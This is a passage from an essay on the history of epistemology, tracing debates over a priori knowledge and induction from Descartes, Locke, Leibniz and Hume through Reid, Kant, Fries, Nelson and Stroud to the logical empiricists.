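Most rationalists now do without the guarantee Descartes sought. Paul notes that contemporary philosophers who share his starting point, that a proposition's seeming true gives us a reason to believe it, accept imperfect reasons that other reasons can defeat. Descartes allowed something like this outside metaphysics. On Paul's reading, seeing a distant animal somewhat clearly gives you some reason to think it is a deer, and a closer look gives you a better one. Van Cleve defended a moderate foundationalism of this kind. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, a basic belief is one that a person is justified in holding without a justifying reason for it, and the belief does not have to be certain.

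If intuition only has to make a belief reasonable, the mere possibility of a deceiver no longer matters much. I can be justified in believing that two and three make five while admitting that I might, in some far-fetched circumstances, be wrong. I don't need to prove first that God exists, and a mistake no longer undermines all my other beliefs, because further reflection can correct it. For instance, Russell's paradox showed that the natural idea that every property determines a set leads to a contradiction, and mathematicians gave up that idea and kept reasoning.

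Descartes's explanation for why what seems true on reflection should be true of a world we did not make was that God arranged it. This is a poor explanation, but rationalists who give up both God and certainty still need one. They can't simply point out that intuition has usually been right, because in mathematics and metaphysics we find out when it was right mostly by further intuition and reasoning. That defense of intuition would still be circular, though less depends on it once certainty is given up.

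## Locke, Leibniz and Hume on what experience can justify

Descartes thought that people are born with certain ideas, including the idea of God from which the Third Meditation starts. These ideas were part of his explanation of how thinking alone can tell us about the world, since God had supplied them. The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), denied that we are born with any ideas and tried to show that experience supplies everything the mind works with.

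### Locke on ideas and knowledge

Locke asks his readers to suppose that the mind begins as white paper with nothing written on it. He calls whatever we think about an "idea", and holds that all our ideas come from experience. Sensation gives us ideas such as yellow, heat and sweetness. Reflection, the mind's awareness of its own operations, gives us ideas such as doubting and willing. The mind can combine these materials but can't make new ones. Locke says that a person who saw only black and white until adulthood would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never tasted a pineapple has of its flavour.

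This theory concerns where ideas come from, but Locke gives reason a large role in justifying the beliefs we form from them. Once a child has the ideas of sweet and bitter, she can tell that they differ, long before she can talk. She accepts that three and four make seven as soon as she can count to seven and understands "equal". Locke holds that she knows this in the same way she knows that a rod is not a cherry, by comparing the ideas and finding that they agree or disagree, so she doesn't have to keep counting things to confirm it. She therefore has a priori justification for a belief made entirely of ideas that came from experience.

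### Locke's dilemma for innate principles

Defenders of innate knowledge argued that all people agree on certain principles, such as that whatever exists exists and that nothing can both be and not be. Locke replied that universal agreement would not prove the principles innate if people could reach it in another way, as they can by comparing ideas. He also denied that everyone agrees, because small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities have never thought of these principles.

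A defender can say that these people have the principles in their minds without being aware of them. Locke then asks what "in the mind" means, and argues that neither available answer helps.

- If a truth is in the mind only when the mind has at some time been aware of it, then children do not have these principles, and the principles are not innate.
- If a truth is in the mind whenever the mind is capable of knowing it, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate. Nobody ever denied that we have the capacity to learn truths, so the doctrine of innate principles adds nothing.

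Locke's opponents had replies to this. One was that people assent to the principles when they come to the use of reason. Locke answers that people also use reason to discover the theorems of geometry, so those would be innate too. Moreover, if reasoning means working out unknown truths from known ones, then someone who discovers an innate principle by reasoning both knew it already and did not know it. Another reply was that people assent to the principles as soon as they understand the words. Locke answers that they do the same with "white is not black", "bitterness is not sweetness" and a similar sentence for every pair of different ideas. If ready assent shows that a principle is innate, then all of these are innate, and so are the ideas of white and bitter that they contain, which he thinks is absurd.

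### Leibniz's reply

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke's book point by point in *New Essays on Human Understanding*. He finished the work around the time of Locke's death in 1704, and it was first published in 1765. It is a dialogue in which Philalethes presents Locke's opinions and Theophilus replies with Leibniz's.

Theophilus says that we plainly have things in our minds without being aware of them, since memory stores countless facts that we aren't thinking about and sometimes can't recall when we need them. If acquired knowledge can be hidden in this way, he sees no reason why nature couldn't also have hidden knowledge there that we never acquired. Philalethes objects that we were once conscious of whatever is in memory. That is true of memory, but it doesn't show that we must once have been conscious of everything in our minds.

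Leibniz also needs to say what innate knowledge is before anyone becomes aware of it, and he does so by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules out of any block. But if the veins in one block already trace the shape of Hercules, then he is in a sense innate in that block and not in a uniform one. The sculptor still has to expose and polish the veins. For some truths, the mind likewise has more than a bare ability to learn them. It has, in an older translation of Leibniz, "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation".

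This answers the dilemma, because a disposition is less than awareness but more than a mere capacity. Leibniz also accepts part of the consequence that Locke found absurd. He grants that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, and that a person could in principle work it out in a study with closed eyes. But he denies that everything we learn is innate. For instance, "sweet is not bitter" is not innate, because the ideas of sweet and bitter come from the senses.

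However, an inborn disposition to believe something doesn't justify the belief, just as an inborn fear of snakes doesn't show that snakes are dangerous. Leibniz therefore needs another argument to show that reason justifies the truths he calls innate, and he has one that doesn't depend on innateness.

### Instances never show that something must be so

Leibniz says that the Greeks and Romans always found that day turns into night and night into day within twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, because it does not happen near the North Pole. Nor is it a necessary truth even in Greece, since the sun might one day cease to exist. Mathematics seems to be different. We don't expect to find a place where two and three make six.

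1. We know that some truths, such as those of arithmetic and geometry, are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise.
2. The senses show us only particular instances.
3. No number of instances, however large, establishes that a general truth is necessary.
4. So the senses do not justify our knowledge that these truths are necessary.
5. So something else justifies it, and this can only be the understanding itself.

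Leibniz thinks that the senses prompt us to think of necessary truths, and that experiments can corroborate them, much as checking a long sum guards against mistakes. He does not claim that we could do mathematics without any experience. But prompting us to think of a truth, or corroborating it, does not prove it, and Euclid gave proofs even of things that anyone can see in a diagram.

An empiricist can resist this argument in several ways. The boldest is to deny step 1 and say we know that seven and five make twelve but not that they must. On this view, as Quine says in a remark the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "necessity resides in the way we talk about things". A radical empiricist can also deny step 3, at least as a complete account of how experience supports beliefs. We don't establish that atoms exist by counting instances of them. Experience supports their existence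 indirectly, by supporting a whole theory that includes them, and perhaps it supports claims of necessity in the same way. A moderate empiricist can accept every step but add, as Hume did, that necessary truths give us no information about the world.

Knowing a truth is also different from knowing that it is necessary. Someone who learns from a calculator that 17 times 23 is 391 has empirical justification for a necessary truth. The American philosopher Saul Kripke later argued that "water is H2O" is both necessary and a discovery of chemistry. So Leibniz's argument doesn't show that we must know necessary truths a priori. It still leaves the problem of how we know that they are necessary, since no laboratory result shows that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else.

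Leibniz objected much less to experience as a guide to what will probably happen. He thought that animals, like people who rely on mere regularities, expect similar cases to turn out alike without asking why, and that this makes animals easy to trap. He said that reason also advises us to expect the future to fit the past, but that the wisest people look for the underlying cause so they know when to expect exceptions. He did not ask what justifies that expectation about the future.

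### Hume's division

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), David Hume divides everything that people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include arithmetic, geometry and whatever else is intuitively or demonstratively certain. We discover them by thinking, and they would remain true if nature contained no circles or triangles. The opposite of a matter of fact is always possible, and we can conceive it clearly. For example, "The sun will not rise tomorrow" involves no contradiction.

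This gives empiricists a reply to Leibniz. They can agree that mathematics is necessary and known by reason, because in mathematics we only trace connections between our own ideas. Physics uses mathematics to describe real bodies, but Hume thinks our information about those bodies comes from experience. For example, it is a law of motion that the force of a moving body depends on its mass and velocity, so a small force with the right machinery can raise a great weight. Geometry gives us the dimensions for the machine, but only experience could have taught us the law, and "all the abstract reasonings in the world" would not have brought us a step closer to it.

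Rationalists reply that mathematics seems to concern more than our ideas, and Hume offers little argument against this. He counts a proposition as a relation of ideas if we cannot conceive its opposite. A rationalist can accept this test and agree that we cannot conceive of a surface that is red and green all over, but hold that this is a fact about surfaces and not only about our ideas.

### The induction argument

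Hume next asks what assures us of facts we are not now perceiving or remembering. He answers that we reason from cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. We learn about causes only from experience. Adam, however perfect his reason, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can conceive of a hundred different outcomes, and before any experience we have no reason to prefer one.

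An empiricist would welcome the argument so far. Hume then asks what supports conclusions from experience. Bread has nourished us in the past, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. These are two different claims, and it is not self-evident that the second follows from the first, so something must connect them. Hume argues as follows that nothing in our reasoning does.

1. Experience informs us directly only about the particular objects and times that we have experienced.
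2. To draw a conclusion about anything else, we must suppose that nature is uniform, so that the future will resemble the past.
3. Any argument for this supposition must be either demonstrative, which is to say about relations of ideas, or probable, which is to say about matters of fact.
4. A demonstration shows that the opposite of its conclusion is contradictory. We can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature will change, so no demonstration shows that it will not.
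5. A probable argument reasons from experience, and so, by step 2, it already supposes that nature is uniform. Anyone who uses one to prove uniformity is "going in a circle".
6. So no argument supports the supposition.

Hume's examples for step 4 are something that looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. These would be astonishing, but we understand clearly what they would be like.

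Hume considers the reply that we infer from many loaves that bread has a hidden power to nourish, and so expect the next loaf to have it too. But we only know that particular loaves had this power at particular times. It might change while the bread looked the same, and to rule this out we would have to reason from experience again. The same objection applies to Leibniz's advice to look for the causes behind a regularity, because we have no more assurance that the causes will stay the same.

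Step 2 is imprecise, because nobody believes that the future will resemble the past in every respect. Hume himself observes that eggs look very much alike, though we don't expect them all to taste the same. We need to know which resemblances we can rely on. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since we learn that from experience. Step 4 is more open to challenge. If we can conceive of a change in the course of nature, we cannot prove by reason alone that there will be none, but we might still be able to prove that a change is unlikely. Hume does not discuss an a priori argument for a merely probable conclusion, and BonJour and other rationalists have tried to supply one.

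For moderate empiricists, the difficulty comes from their own principles. They hold that a belief can be justified only by the meanings of words or by experience, and the belief that nature is uniform seems to be justified by neither. It is not true by meaning, since we can deny it without contradiction, and any argument for it from experience already assumes it. If it lacks justification, so does every belief that depends on it, including the belief that the next loaf of bread will nourish us and all of natural science. Empiricism could survive this as the view that experience is our only source of justification and justifies very little, but few empiricists have wanted that. They have mostly tried either to show that the circularity is harmless or, like Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz, to argue that induction is our best method even if we cannot prove it reliable.

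Rationalists also expect bread to nourish them, and they are no better placed than empiricists to justify that expectation unless they can show by reason that nature is at least probably uniform.

### What supports Hume's own principles?

At the end of Book I of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke wrote that for his own principles he could only appeal to people's "unprejudiced Experience, and Observation", a remark used as the motto of the teaching notes *Innate Ideas*. Hume made the same appeal in more detail. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he divides perceptions into impressions, which are vivid (a pain, or the sight of red in sunshine), and ideas, which are the faint images of impressions that we use in thinking. A complex idea need not copy a corresponding impression, since he can imagine a city with pavements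 of gold and walls of rubies without having seen one. But he claims that simple ideas always derive from simple impressions that resemble them. This is the first principle of his philosophy, and commentators call it the copy principle.

Hume argues that simple ideas are copied from impressions much as a scientist might argue for a causal law. Whenever he examines a simple idea he finds a matching impression, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to produce an exception. He concludes that the match is too regular to be chance, and that the impressions must cause the ideas because they always come first. As evidence, he notes that we give a child the idea of scarlet by showing her something scarlet, and that people born blind lack ideas of colour.

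So the copy principle is an induction, and a matter of fact. If Hume's argument about induction is right, no reasoning shows that the principle will hold for the next idea we examine. The principle is not self-defeating, because Hume never says that we should give up inductions. But this does limit his use of it to expose meaningless philosophical terms by asking which impression the supposed idea came from. If a metaphysician claims to have an idea with no matching impression, the claim might be empty, or the idea might be an exception to the principle.

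Hume himself describes one exception. Suppose someone has seen every colour except a single shade of blue. When he sees all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap. Hume thinks he could form an idea of the missing shade without having seen it, and admits that simple ideas therefore do not always come from matching impressions. But he says the case is so singular that it is hardly worth changing the general maxim for it.

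Hume concedes too little. Sounds and tastes also come in graded series, so there could be as many exceptions as there are gaps. The copy principle could still describe what usually happens, but a principle with exceptions cannot by itself show that an idea is empty. A somewhat weaker claim survives, that we can form a simple idea only if we have had either a matching impression or closely similar ones. Someone who had never seen any colour could not fill the gap. The weaker claim is probably enough for most of Hume's purposes, since no one arrives at the idea of an immaterial substance by noticing a gap between two neighbouring impressions. His induction argument is unaffected, because the copy principle is not one of its premises.

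In step 3, Hume uses the division into relations of ideas and matters of fact to limit the arguments that could support induction. This raises the more difficult question of which of the two kinds the division itself belongs to.

Hume's division of propositions into relations of ideas and matters of fact might itself be a relation of ideas. By logic, the denial of any proposition is either contradictory or not. But Hume also claims that when the denial is not contradictory, we can learn whether the proposition is true only from experience. Rationalists deny this without any obvious contradiction. Hume could define "matter of fact" so that his claim came out true, but rationalists would then say that some truths about the world are neither matters of fact nor relations of ideas.

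Alternatively, the division might be a matter of fact about human beings, which Hume learned by reviewing what people have managed to find out. This fits his way of working, since he speaks of "enumerating all the branches of human knowledge" to see whether any of them could supply the missing argument. In that case the division itself rests on induction, and a new kind of knowledge could refute it. Hume's argument that no reasoning supports induction would then rely on induction too. A sceptic can accept this, because the argument would still show that people who trust induction are committed to a conclusion they don't like. It is more awkward for an empiricist who wants to use the division to rule out rationalism in advance.

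At the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume recommends burning any book of theology or metaphysics that contains neither abstract reasoning about quantity or number nor experimental reasoning about matters of fact. The *Enquiry* itself meets this standard if it counts as experimental reasoning about the human mind. The logical empiricists, who revived Hume's division in the twentieth century, had a similar problem showing that their principle that meaningful statements must be either analytic or verifiable met its own standard.

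### Custom

Hume argues that custom, or habit, leads us from past loaves to the next one, since no argument does. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, he says that after seeing flame and heat together many times, we expect heat when we see flame. Reason draws the same conclusion about circles from examining one as it would from examining every circle in the universe. But no one who had seen only one body move after a push would conclude that all bodies do. We draw that conclusion only after many cases, although the thousandth is no different from the first. Because repetition adds no new premise, Hume attributes the conclusion to habit.

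We do not choose the resulting belief. Hume describes it as a more vivid and steady way of conceiving a thing than imagination alone can produce, and says that in the right circumstances it is as unavoidable as love for someone who does us good. He thinks this is fortunate, because reason is slow, absent in infancy and often mistaken, and so would be a poor thing to rely on for survival. A child who has burned herself on a candle avoids the next one without being able to give any argument for doing so. Hume thus extends to everyone the reliance on habit that Leibniz had attributed to animals and unreflective people.

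Custom is also part of Hume's answer to the regress of reasons. He says that a chain of reasons must end in something present to the senses or memory, or the belief has no foundation. A historian, for example, works back through books and testimony to eyewitnesses. But the observation at the end of the chain supports the belief only because custom carries the mind from each link to the next.

Hume's theory of custom explains why we make inductive inferences, but explaining a practice need not justify it, since people also pick up foolish expectations by habit. The theory is itself an inference from repeated observations, so using it to prove induction reliable would be epistemically circular. Hume writes that our thoughts and the natural world are in "a kind of pre-established harmony", borrowing Leibniz's phrase for the match between soul and body, but his evidence is that our thoughts have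 matched the course of nature so far.

Hume is less clearly a sceptic about the justification of inductive beliefs than his reputation suggests. He allows that we may "justly" infer future cases from past ones, and denies only that we do so by a chain of reasoning. He says that he is quite satisfied as an agent, but that as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation of the inference. So he might have meant that induction needs no foundation in argument, or that it needs one and lacks it. Either way, he left empiricists without a justification of the inferences on which their account of human knowledge depends.

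### Reid's first principles

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought it was a mistake to demand a foundation. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) he lists first principles that nature leads us to accept and that neither need proof nor can be proved. Among them are that we may trust our distinct memories, that the things we distinctly perceive really exist, and that what will happen in nature will probably be like what has happened in similar circumstances. He also includes a principle about all our faculties together, that the natural powers by which we tell truth from error are not fallacious.

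Reid has an argument against philosophers who accept some of these principles and ask for proof of the others. Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), imagines a sceptic who will believe in an external world only if reason can prove that it exists. Why, he asks, should we believe reason more than perception? "They came both out of the same shop", and if the maker has sold us one faulty article, we have no grounds for confidence in the other. In steps:

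1. The sceptic uses reason to judge whether perception is reliable.
2. The sceptic cannot prove that reason is reliable without using reason.
3. Perception is in the same position, and we were born with both.
4. So the sceptic should either trust both or doubt both.

A sceptic who doubts both reason and the senses is consistent but can offer no argument, since every argument uses reasoning. Reid would rather trust both. This reply works well against Descartes, who uses clear and distinct perceptions to prove God's existence and then relies on God to vouch for the senses. It works less well against Hume, who did not favour reason over our other faculties and thought nature was wise not to leave the conduct of life to reason. Falkenstein explains in *Early Modern Philosophy* that the last section of the *Enquiry* takes up sceptical arguments against intuition and demonstration as well as against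 the senses.

Reid is usually counted as a British empiricist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy praises the *Inquiry* for its extensive use of observational data to support claims about perception. Yet his principle about the future is not true by meaning, and he does not think we learn it from experience. If we are justified in believing it, then something other than experience can justify beliefs about the world, which is most of what BonJour means by rationalism. Reid avoids Hume's problem by rejecting the moderate empiricist's claim that there are only two kinds of justification.

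Reid needs a way to identify first principles, since otherwise a person could give that title to any belief they didn't want to defend. He suggests signs such as wide agreement across ages and nations, the absurdity of the opposite, and how early the belief appears in life. These are sensible signs, but we have to use our faculties to look for them. Reid accepts this. He treats the trustworthiness of our faculties as one of the beliefs those faculties give us, and he doesn't pretend to have an independent proof of it.

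Hume could also reply that he has a reason for treating induction differently from deduction. In a valid deduction the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, whereas an inductive conclusion can be false however many observations support it. But this shows only that induction is fallible, and Reid claimed no more than that the future will *probably* resemble the past. To trust deduction while doubting induction altogether, Hume would also need to explain why an argument for modus ponens may rely on modus ponens but an argument for induction may not rely on induction.

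## Kant's alternative, and the claim that no theory of knowledge can come first

Hume sorted everything people can know into relations of ideas and matters of fact, but the belief that nature is uniform fitted neither category. Immanuel Kant concluded that Hume had left something out, and argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that we know some truths that are both synthetic and a priori, such as the principle that every event has a cause. This principle is synthetic because we can deny it without contradicting ourselves, and a priori because it means that events must have causes, and Kant agreed with Leibniz that no number of instances shows that something must be so.

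### Conditions of having experience

We can check an analytic judgement by examining its subject concept, and an empirical one by consulting experience. For judgements that are neither, Kant asked a question that Marshall quotes in *Does Kant Demand Explanations for All Synthetic A Priori Claims?*. If I go beyond a concept A to connect it with another concept B, and have no experience to consult, what do I rely on? Kant told all metaphysicians to stop work until they could answer this.

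Kant's own answer is that the mind contributes something to experience. On his account, we can sense outer objects only as being in space, so geometry, which describes space, is true of every outer object we could ever sense. The astronomer Arthur Eddington later used a comparison that fits this idea. A fisherman who knows that his net has a two-inch mesh can say, before he casts it, that no fish in his catch will be shorter than two inches.

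Philosophers call reasoning of this kind a transcendental argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, it relies on the claim that X is a necessary condition for the possibility of Y. The arguer picks a Y that the sceptic accepts, such as the fact that we have experiences, and an X that the sceptic doubts. If X is necessary for Y, the sceptic has to accept X too.

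### Why every event should have a cause

Kant makes his argument about causes in the Second Analogy, a section of the *Critique*. His examples are looking at a house and watching a ship drift downstream.

1. We experience events, such as the ship's moving, and can tell them apart from things that stay as they are, such as the house.
2. In both cases our perceptions come one after another. I see the roof and then the ground floor, although they exist at the same time, and I see the ship upstream and then downstream.
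3. So the order of my perceptions does not by itself tell me whether anything happened. I cannot settle the matter by looking at time itself, because nobody perceives time itself.
4. The difference is that I could have looked at the house from the bottom up, but I could not have seen the ship downstream first. In the case of the ship, the order is fixed.
5. I can take the order to be fixed only if I take the later state to follow from what came before according to a rule, which is to say that something caused the change.
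6. So we can experience events only if they have causes, and every event that we can experience has one.

This gives Kant a reply to Hume, who thought that we come to believe in causes after often seeing one kind of event follow another. If Kant is right, we could not have experienced one event following another without already treating changes as caused, so repetition cannot have taught us to treat them that way. His reply to Leibniz is that reason does supply necessary truths about the world, but we can prove them only for things we could experience, so the proof does not cover God, the soul or the world as a whole.

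Step 5 is the weakest. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that it confuses two necessities. If the ship moved downstream while I watched, my perceptions had to come in the order they did, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. A defender can reply that Kant is asking how I could ever determine that the ship had moved, and that I do this by relying on what I know about ships and currents. That is plausible, but it shows only that I need some causal knowledge, not that every event has a cause. Modern physics makes the stronger conclusion doubtful. Standard quantum mechanics gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, but no cause of its decaying at one moment instead of another. Physicists can still experience the resulting click of a Geiger counter as an event.

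If the argument works, it shows that whatever happens to the person who eats the next loaf of bread will have some cause. It doesn't show that the loaf will nourish them, because Kant thought we have to learn from experience what causes what. So the argument doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction.

Kant's principles hold of things as they appear to us, but we cannot know whether they hold of things as they are in themselves. Kant accepted this limit because it was also how he meant to stop metaphysicians from making claims about matters beyond all experience. Leibniz would have thought that accepting it meant giving up what he most wanted to know.

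### What explains the explanation?

Kant explains how geometry is possible by claiming that space is the form in which we sense things. Marshall uses the name "Regress Puzzle" for the difficulty about the status of such claims.

- If the claim is empirical, it cannot explain a necessary truth, and Kant in any case bars everything empirical from his critique of reason.
- If it is analytic, it only spells out a definition, and it is hard to see how definitions could explain why at most three lines can meet at right angles at a point.
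- If it is synthetic and a priori, it is a claim of the very kind that Kant said needed explaining.

The logical empiricist A. J. Ayer complained that Kant's solutions only move the mystery one stage further back. Marshall replies that Kant demanded an explanation only of synthetic a priori claims about things supposed to exist independently of experience. Claims about our own minds are different because we can learn some of them by reflecting on how we think. This makes Kant consistent, but it also means that his system rests on something much like rational insight, which he trusts only when it concerns the mind. He would need to explain to a sceptic why we should have better insight into our own minds than into anything else.

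Marshall mentions another possible starting point, the principle of contradiction, which Kant never tries to derive from anything. Even if the principle supports itself, that would not justify it, since "Every judgment with seven words is true" has seven words and so also supports itself, yet nobody accepts it.

### Hegel's swimmer

Hegel (1830), in the *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences*, objected to Kant's advice that philosophers examine our capacity for knowledge before using it, as a worker should get to know a tool before starting a job. Hegel points out that we can test other tools without doing the job they are for, such as by checking a hammer's handle for cracks. But anyone who examines knowledge is already trying to know something, so Hegel says that "to seek to know before we know" is as absurd as refusing to enter the water until one has learned to swim.

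Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early follower of Kant, had tried to avoid the problem by starting from assumptions he called provisional and hoping to reach a secure truth later. Hegel answered that a provisional assumption is still an assumption. He thought we should examine the forms of thought while using them and let their limits emerge.

Hegel's objection is not decisive, because Kant did not propose to examine all knowledge without using any. He relied on logic and reflection throughout, and used them to test the claims of metaphysics. This is no more absurd than a person who can swim a little using the shallow end to find out whether she is ready for the deep end. But Hegel is right that Kant never tested the abilities he relied on in the same way.

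### Fries's trilemma

Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843), a German follower of Kant, tried to identify what Kant's proofs rest on. He saw three ways to treat a statement that someone questions. We can accept it without justification, which is dogmatism. We can justify it by other statements, which need justifying in turn, and so begin a regress. Or we can trace it back to something in the mind that is not a statement, such as a perception, an approach critics call psychologism. This third option replaces the circular reasoning in Agrippa's modes, which matters because a perception might support a statement without needing support itself.

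Fries chose psychology. He held that we have immediate knowledge, which is neither a judgement nor the result of one, and that judgements are justified when they repeat it. Seeing a sheet of paper is the simplest case of immediate knowledge. He thought the principle of causality also repeats immediate knowledge, but of a kind we are not directly aware of and have to uncover by studying our own minds.

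The obvious objection is that a fact about how people think cannot show that every event has a cause. Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who revived Fries's work, answers it in *The Impossibility of the "Theory of Knowledge"* (1912), first given as a lecture in Bologna in 1911. Mathematicians have proved that Euclid's parallel postulate cannot be derived from his other axioms, but that proof is about the postulate and gives no grounds for believing it. Similarly, Nelson argues, psychology is meant to show that we have immediate knowledge of the causal principle, but the grounds for the principle lie in that knowledge, not in psychology. Herrmann (2016), in *Jakob Friedrich Fries und der Psychologismusstreit*, also argues that the label "psychologism" does not fit Fries.

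Although psychology isn't the premise of the argument, we still need a reason to think that it uncovers knowledge and not just deep-seated conviction. According to *Nelson, Leonard (1882–1927)*, Fries's answer was "reason's faith in itself". Anyone who tries to know anything already has this faith, and nobody can check it by comparing knowledge with its objects, because we reach the objects only by knowing them. This is close to Reid's position, and Fries, like Reid, admits that he has no independent proof.

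Nelson also argues that the causal principle comes from neither reflection nor intuition, because analysing concepts gives no new knowledge and no metaphysical truth is obvious at a glance. He rejects Hume's view that it comes from habit, because habit can explain why one idea calls up another but not how we get the idea that things are necessarily connected. He concludes that the principle must have another source. But this shows at most that we got the *idea* of necessary connection from somewhere else, and we can be wrong to apply an idea wherever it came from.

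### Nelson's proof that there can be no theory of knowledge

Nelson uses "theory of knowledge" to mean an inquiry that sets out to test whether our knowledge is valid at all. He argues that no such inquiry can succeed.

1. To test whether a piece of supposed knowledge is valid, we need a criterion.
2. The criterion is either itself a piece of knowledge or not.
3. If it is, then its own validity is in question, and we cannot use it to settle the question.
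4. If it is not, we must still know that it is a criterion before we can apply it.
5. To know that, we would already have to have applied it.
6. So there can be no such criterion.

Suppose the criterion is agreement among thinkers. To use it, we would have to know that agreement marks truth, and to learn that we would have to check whether everyone agrees that it does. Nelson makes the same objection to obviousness as a criterion, and to the pragmatists' proposal that true beliefs are the useful ones.

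He does not side with the sceptics. He thinks they share the assumption that causes the trouble, which is that we may assert only what we have verified. (He also rejects the popular refutation of scepticism. A person who claims to know that she knows nothing contradicts herself, but this shows only that she does not know it, not that she knows something.)

The proof depends on step 4, which assumes that nobody can use a criterion without first knowing that it is one. The problem of the criterion and Arnauld's objection to Descartes depend on the same assumption, and Van Cleve's answer to Arnauld also works here. If obviousness justifies beliefs, it can justify a person's first obvious beliefs before she has any opinion about obviousness, and it can later justify her belief that obvious beliefs are true.

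Nelson can reply that a theory of knowledge treats all knowledge as doubtful until tested, so the theorist is not entitled to her first obvious belief. His proof succeeds against a theory that starts that way, and he supports it with a second proof. A theory that takes no knowledge for granted has only concepts to start from, and concepts yield only analytic judgements. If the concept of A contains B, and the concept of B contains C, then the concept of A already contains C, so no chain of such steps leads to a synthetic conclusion. But few theories of knowledge have to start from nothing, and neither proof refutes a theory that begins with some beliefs and examines the others.

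Nelson also has to drop the demand that we know a criterion is correct before using it. His own criterion is that a judgement is true if it repeats immediate knowledge, and this is itself a judgement. If he has to know that it is correct before using it, his argument defeats his own theory. If he does not, then neither do people who use obviousness as the criterion. The same is true of people who use usefulness, and they may well find it useful to believe that useful beliefs are true. Dropping the demand makes a theory of knowledge possible, but it does not help anyone choose between rival criteria that all meet their own standard.

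### Stroud's objection

Transcendental arguments returned to discussion with Strawson's *Individuals* (1959), which tried to use them without Kant's claim that we know only appearances. Stroud's *Transcendental Arguments* (1968) raised an objection that most philosophers have since accepted. Whenever someone argues that thought or language is possible only if some statement is true, a sceptic can reply that it is enough for us to believe the statement, or for it to look true. The lecture notes *Part II Metaphysics* apply this objection to Kant, concluding that our experience of events shows only that there *seem* to be causal relations.

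We need a further premise to get from how things seem to us to how they are. One candidate is verificationism, the view that a statement means something only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who has proved verificationism can use it against the sceptic directly, and no longer needs the transcendental argument. Kant's premise was that the objects of experience are appearances, which must be the way we have to experience them. This gives him an answer to Stroud, but it relies on the part of his philosophy that Strawson wanted to do without.

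Some defenders deny that there is always a gap between what experience requires us to believe and what it requires to be true. Quassim Cassam suggested in 1987 that experience may require physical objects themselves, not merely belief in them. If so, belief can't be substituted for the objects. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks Stroud has refuted every such argument in advance, but the defender must still show, for a particular argument, that belief would not be enough.

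The Compêndio em Linha de Problemas de Filosofia Analítica's *Argumentos Trancendentais* (2014) lists Strawson and Stroud among several philosophers who gave up hope of refuting the global sceptic in this way. Stroud came to think that a transcendental argument can show a belief to be "invulnerable". It would be absurd for me to say "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining", though both halves could be true. Similarly, if nobody can think without believing in causes, nobody can consistently conclude that there are none, but the belief could still be false. Stroud admitted that this is unsatisfying.

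Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, tries to recover the stronger result by asking what entitles Stroud to apply his objection to every transcendental argument. It isn't enough to say that believing something does not make it true, because the defender infers the truth of a statement from its being necessary for experience, not from our believing it. Schüz thinks that the objection needs a transcendental argument of its own:

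1. To attribute beliefs about the world to anyone, we must think of the facts as independent of what people believe.
2. So we must be able to conceive that all our beliefs about the world are false.
3. One of those beliefs is that there are facts independent of what we believe. We must be able to conceive that this is false too.
4. If it were false, the facts would depend on our beliefs, and then some of our beliefs would be true.
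5. So we cannot, after all, conceive that all of them are false.

Schüz argues that Stroud's followers can escape the contradiction between steps 2 and 5 only by exempting the beliefs that make up our standard of objectivity. They would have to hold that it makes no sense to ask whether these beliefs are objectively true, much as Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. Transcendental arguments could then establish truths of this special kind.

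Step 4 is doubtful, because a fact can depend on a belief and still make that belief false. If someone believes that nobody has any beliefs, the fact that somebody has a belief may depend on that very belief, yet it refutes it. Even if the argument works, it protects only what belongs to our standard of objectivity. The principle that every event has a cause hardly seems to belong to it, since physicists treat radioactive decay as an objective fact without assigning a cause to its timing. A sceptic about that principle needs only a narrow version of Stroud's objection, that Kant's observer could tell the moving ship from the house if she merely believed the ship's movement had a cause.

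## The logical empiricists and the status of their own principle

In the 1920s a group of philosophers and scientists known as the Vienna Circle met regularly around the philosopher Moritz Schlick. They denied that any truth is both synthetic and a priori, as Kant thought the principle of causality was. They returned to Hume's two kinds of proposition and added that a sentence belonging to neither kind makes no claim that could be true or false. This view is called logical empiricism or logical positivism. After studying in Vienna, Ayer gave English readers its best-known statement in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936).

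### Logic and mathematics without rationalism

Ayer thought logic and mathematics were the hardest case for empiricists. Like Hume, he held that observation can show at best that a general claim about the world is probable. But "2 × 5 = 10" seems certain and necessary. An empiricist can deny either that it is necessary or that it is about the world. If neither works, Ayer says, empiricists must "give way to rationalism" and accept as a mystery that thought can tell us about objects nobody has observed.

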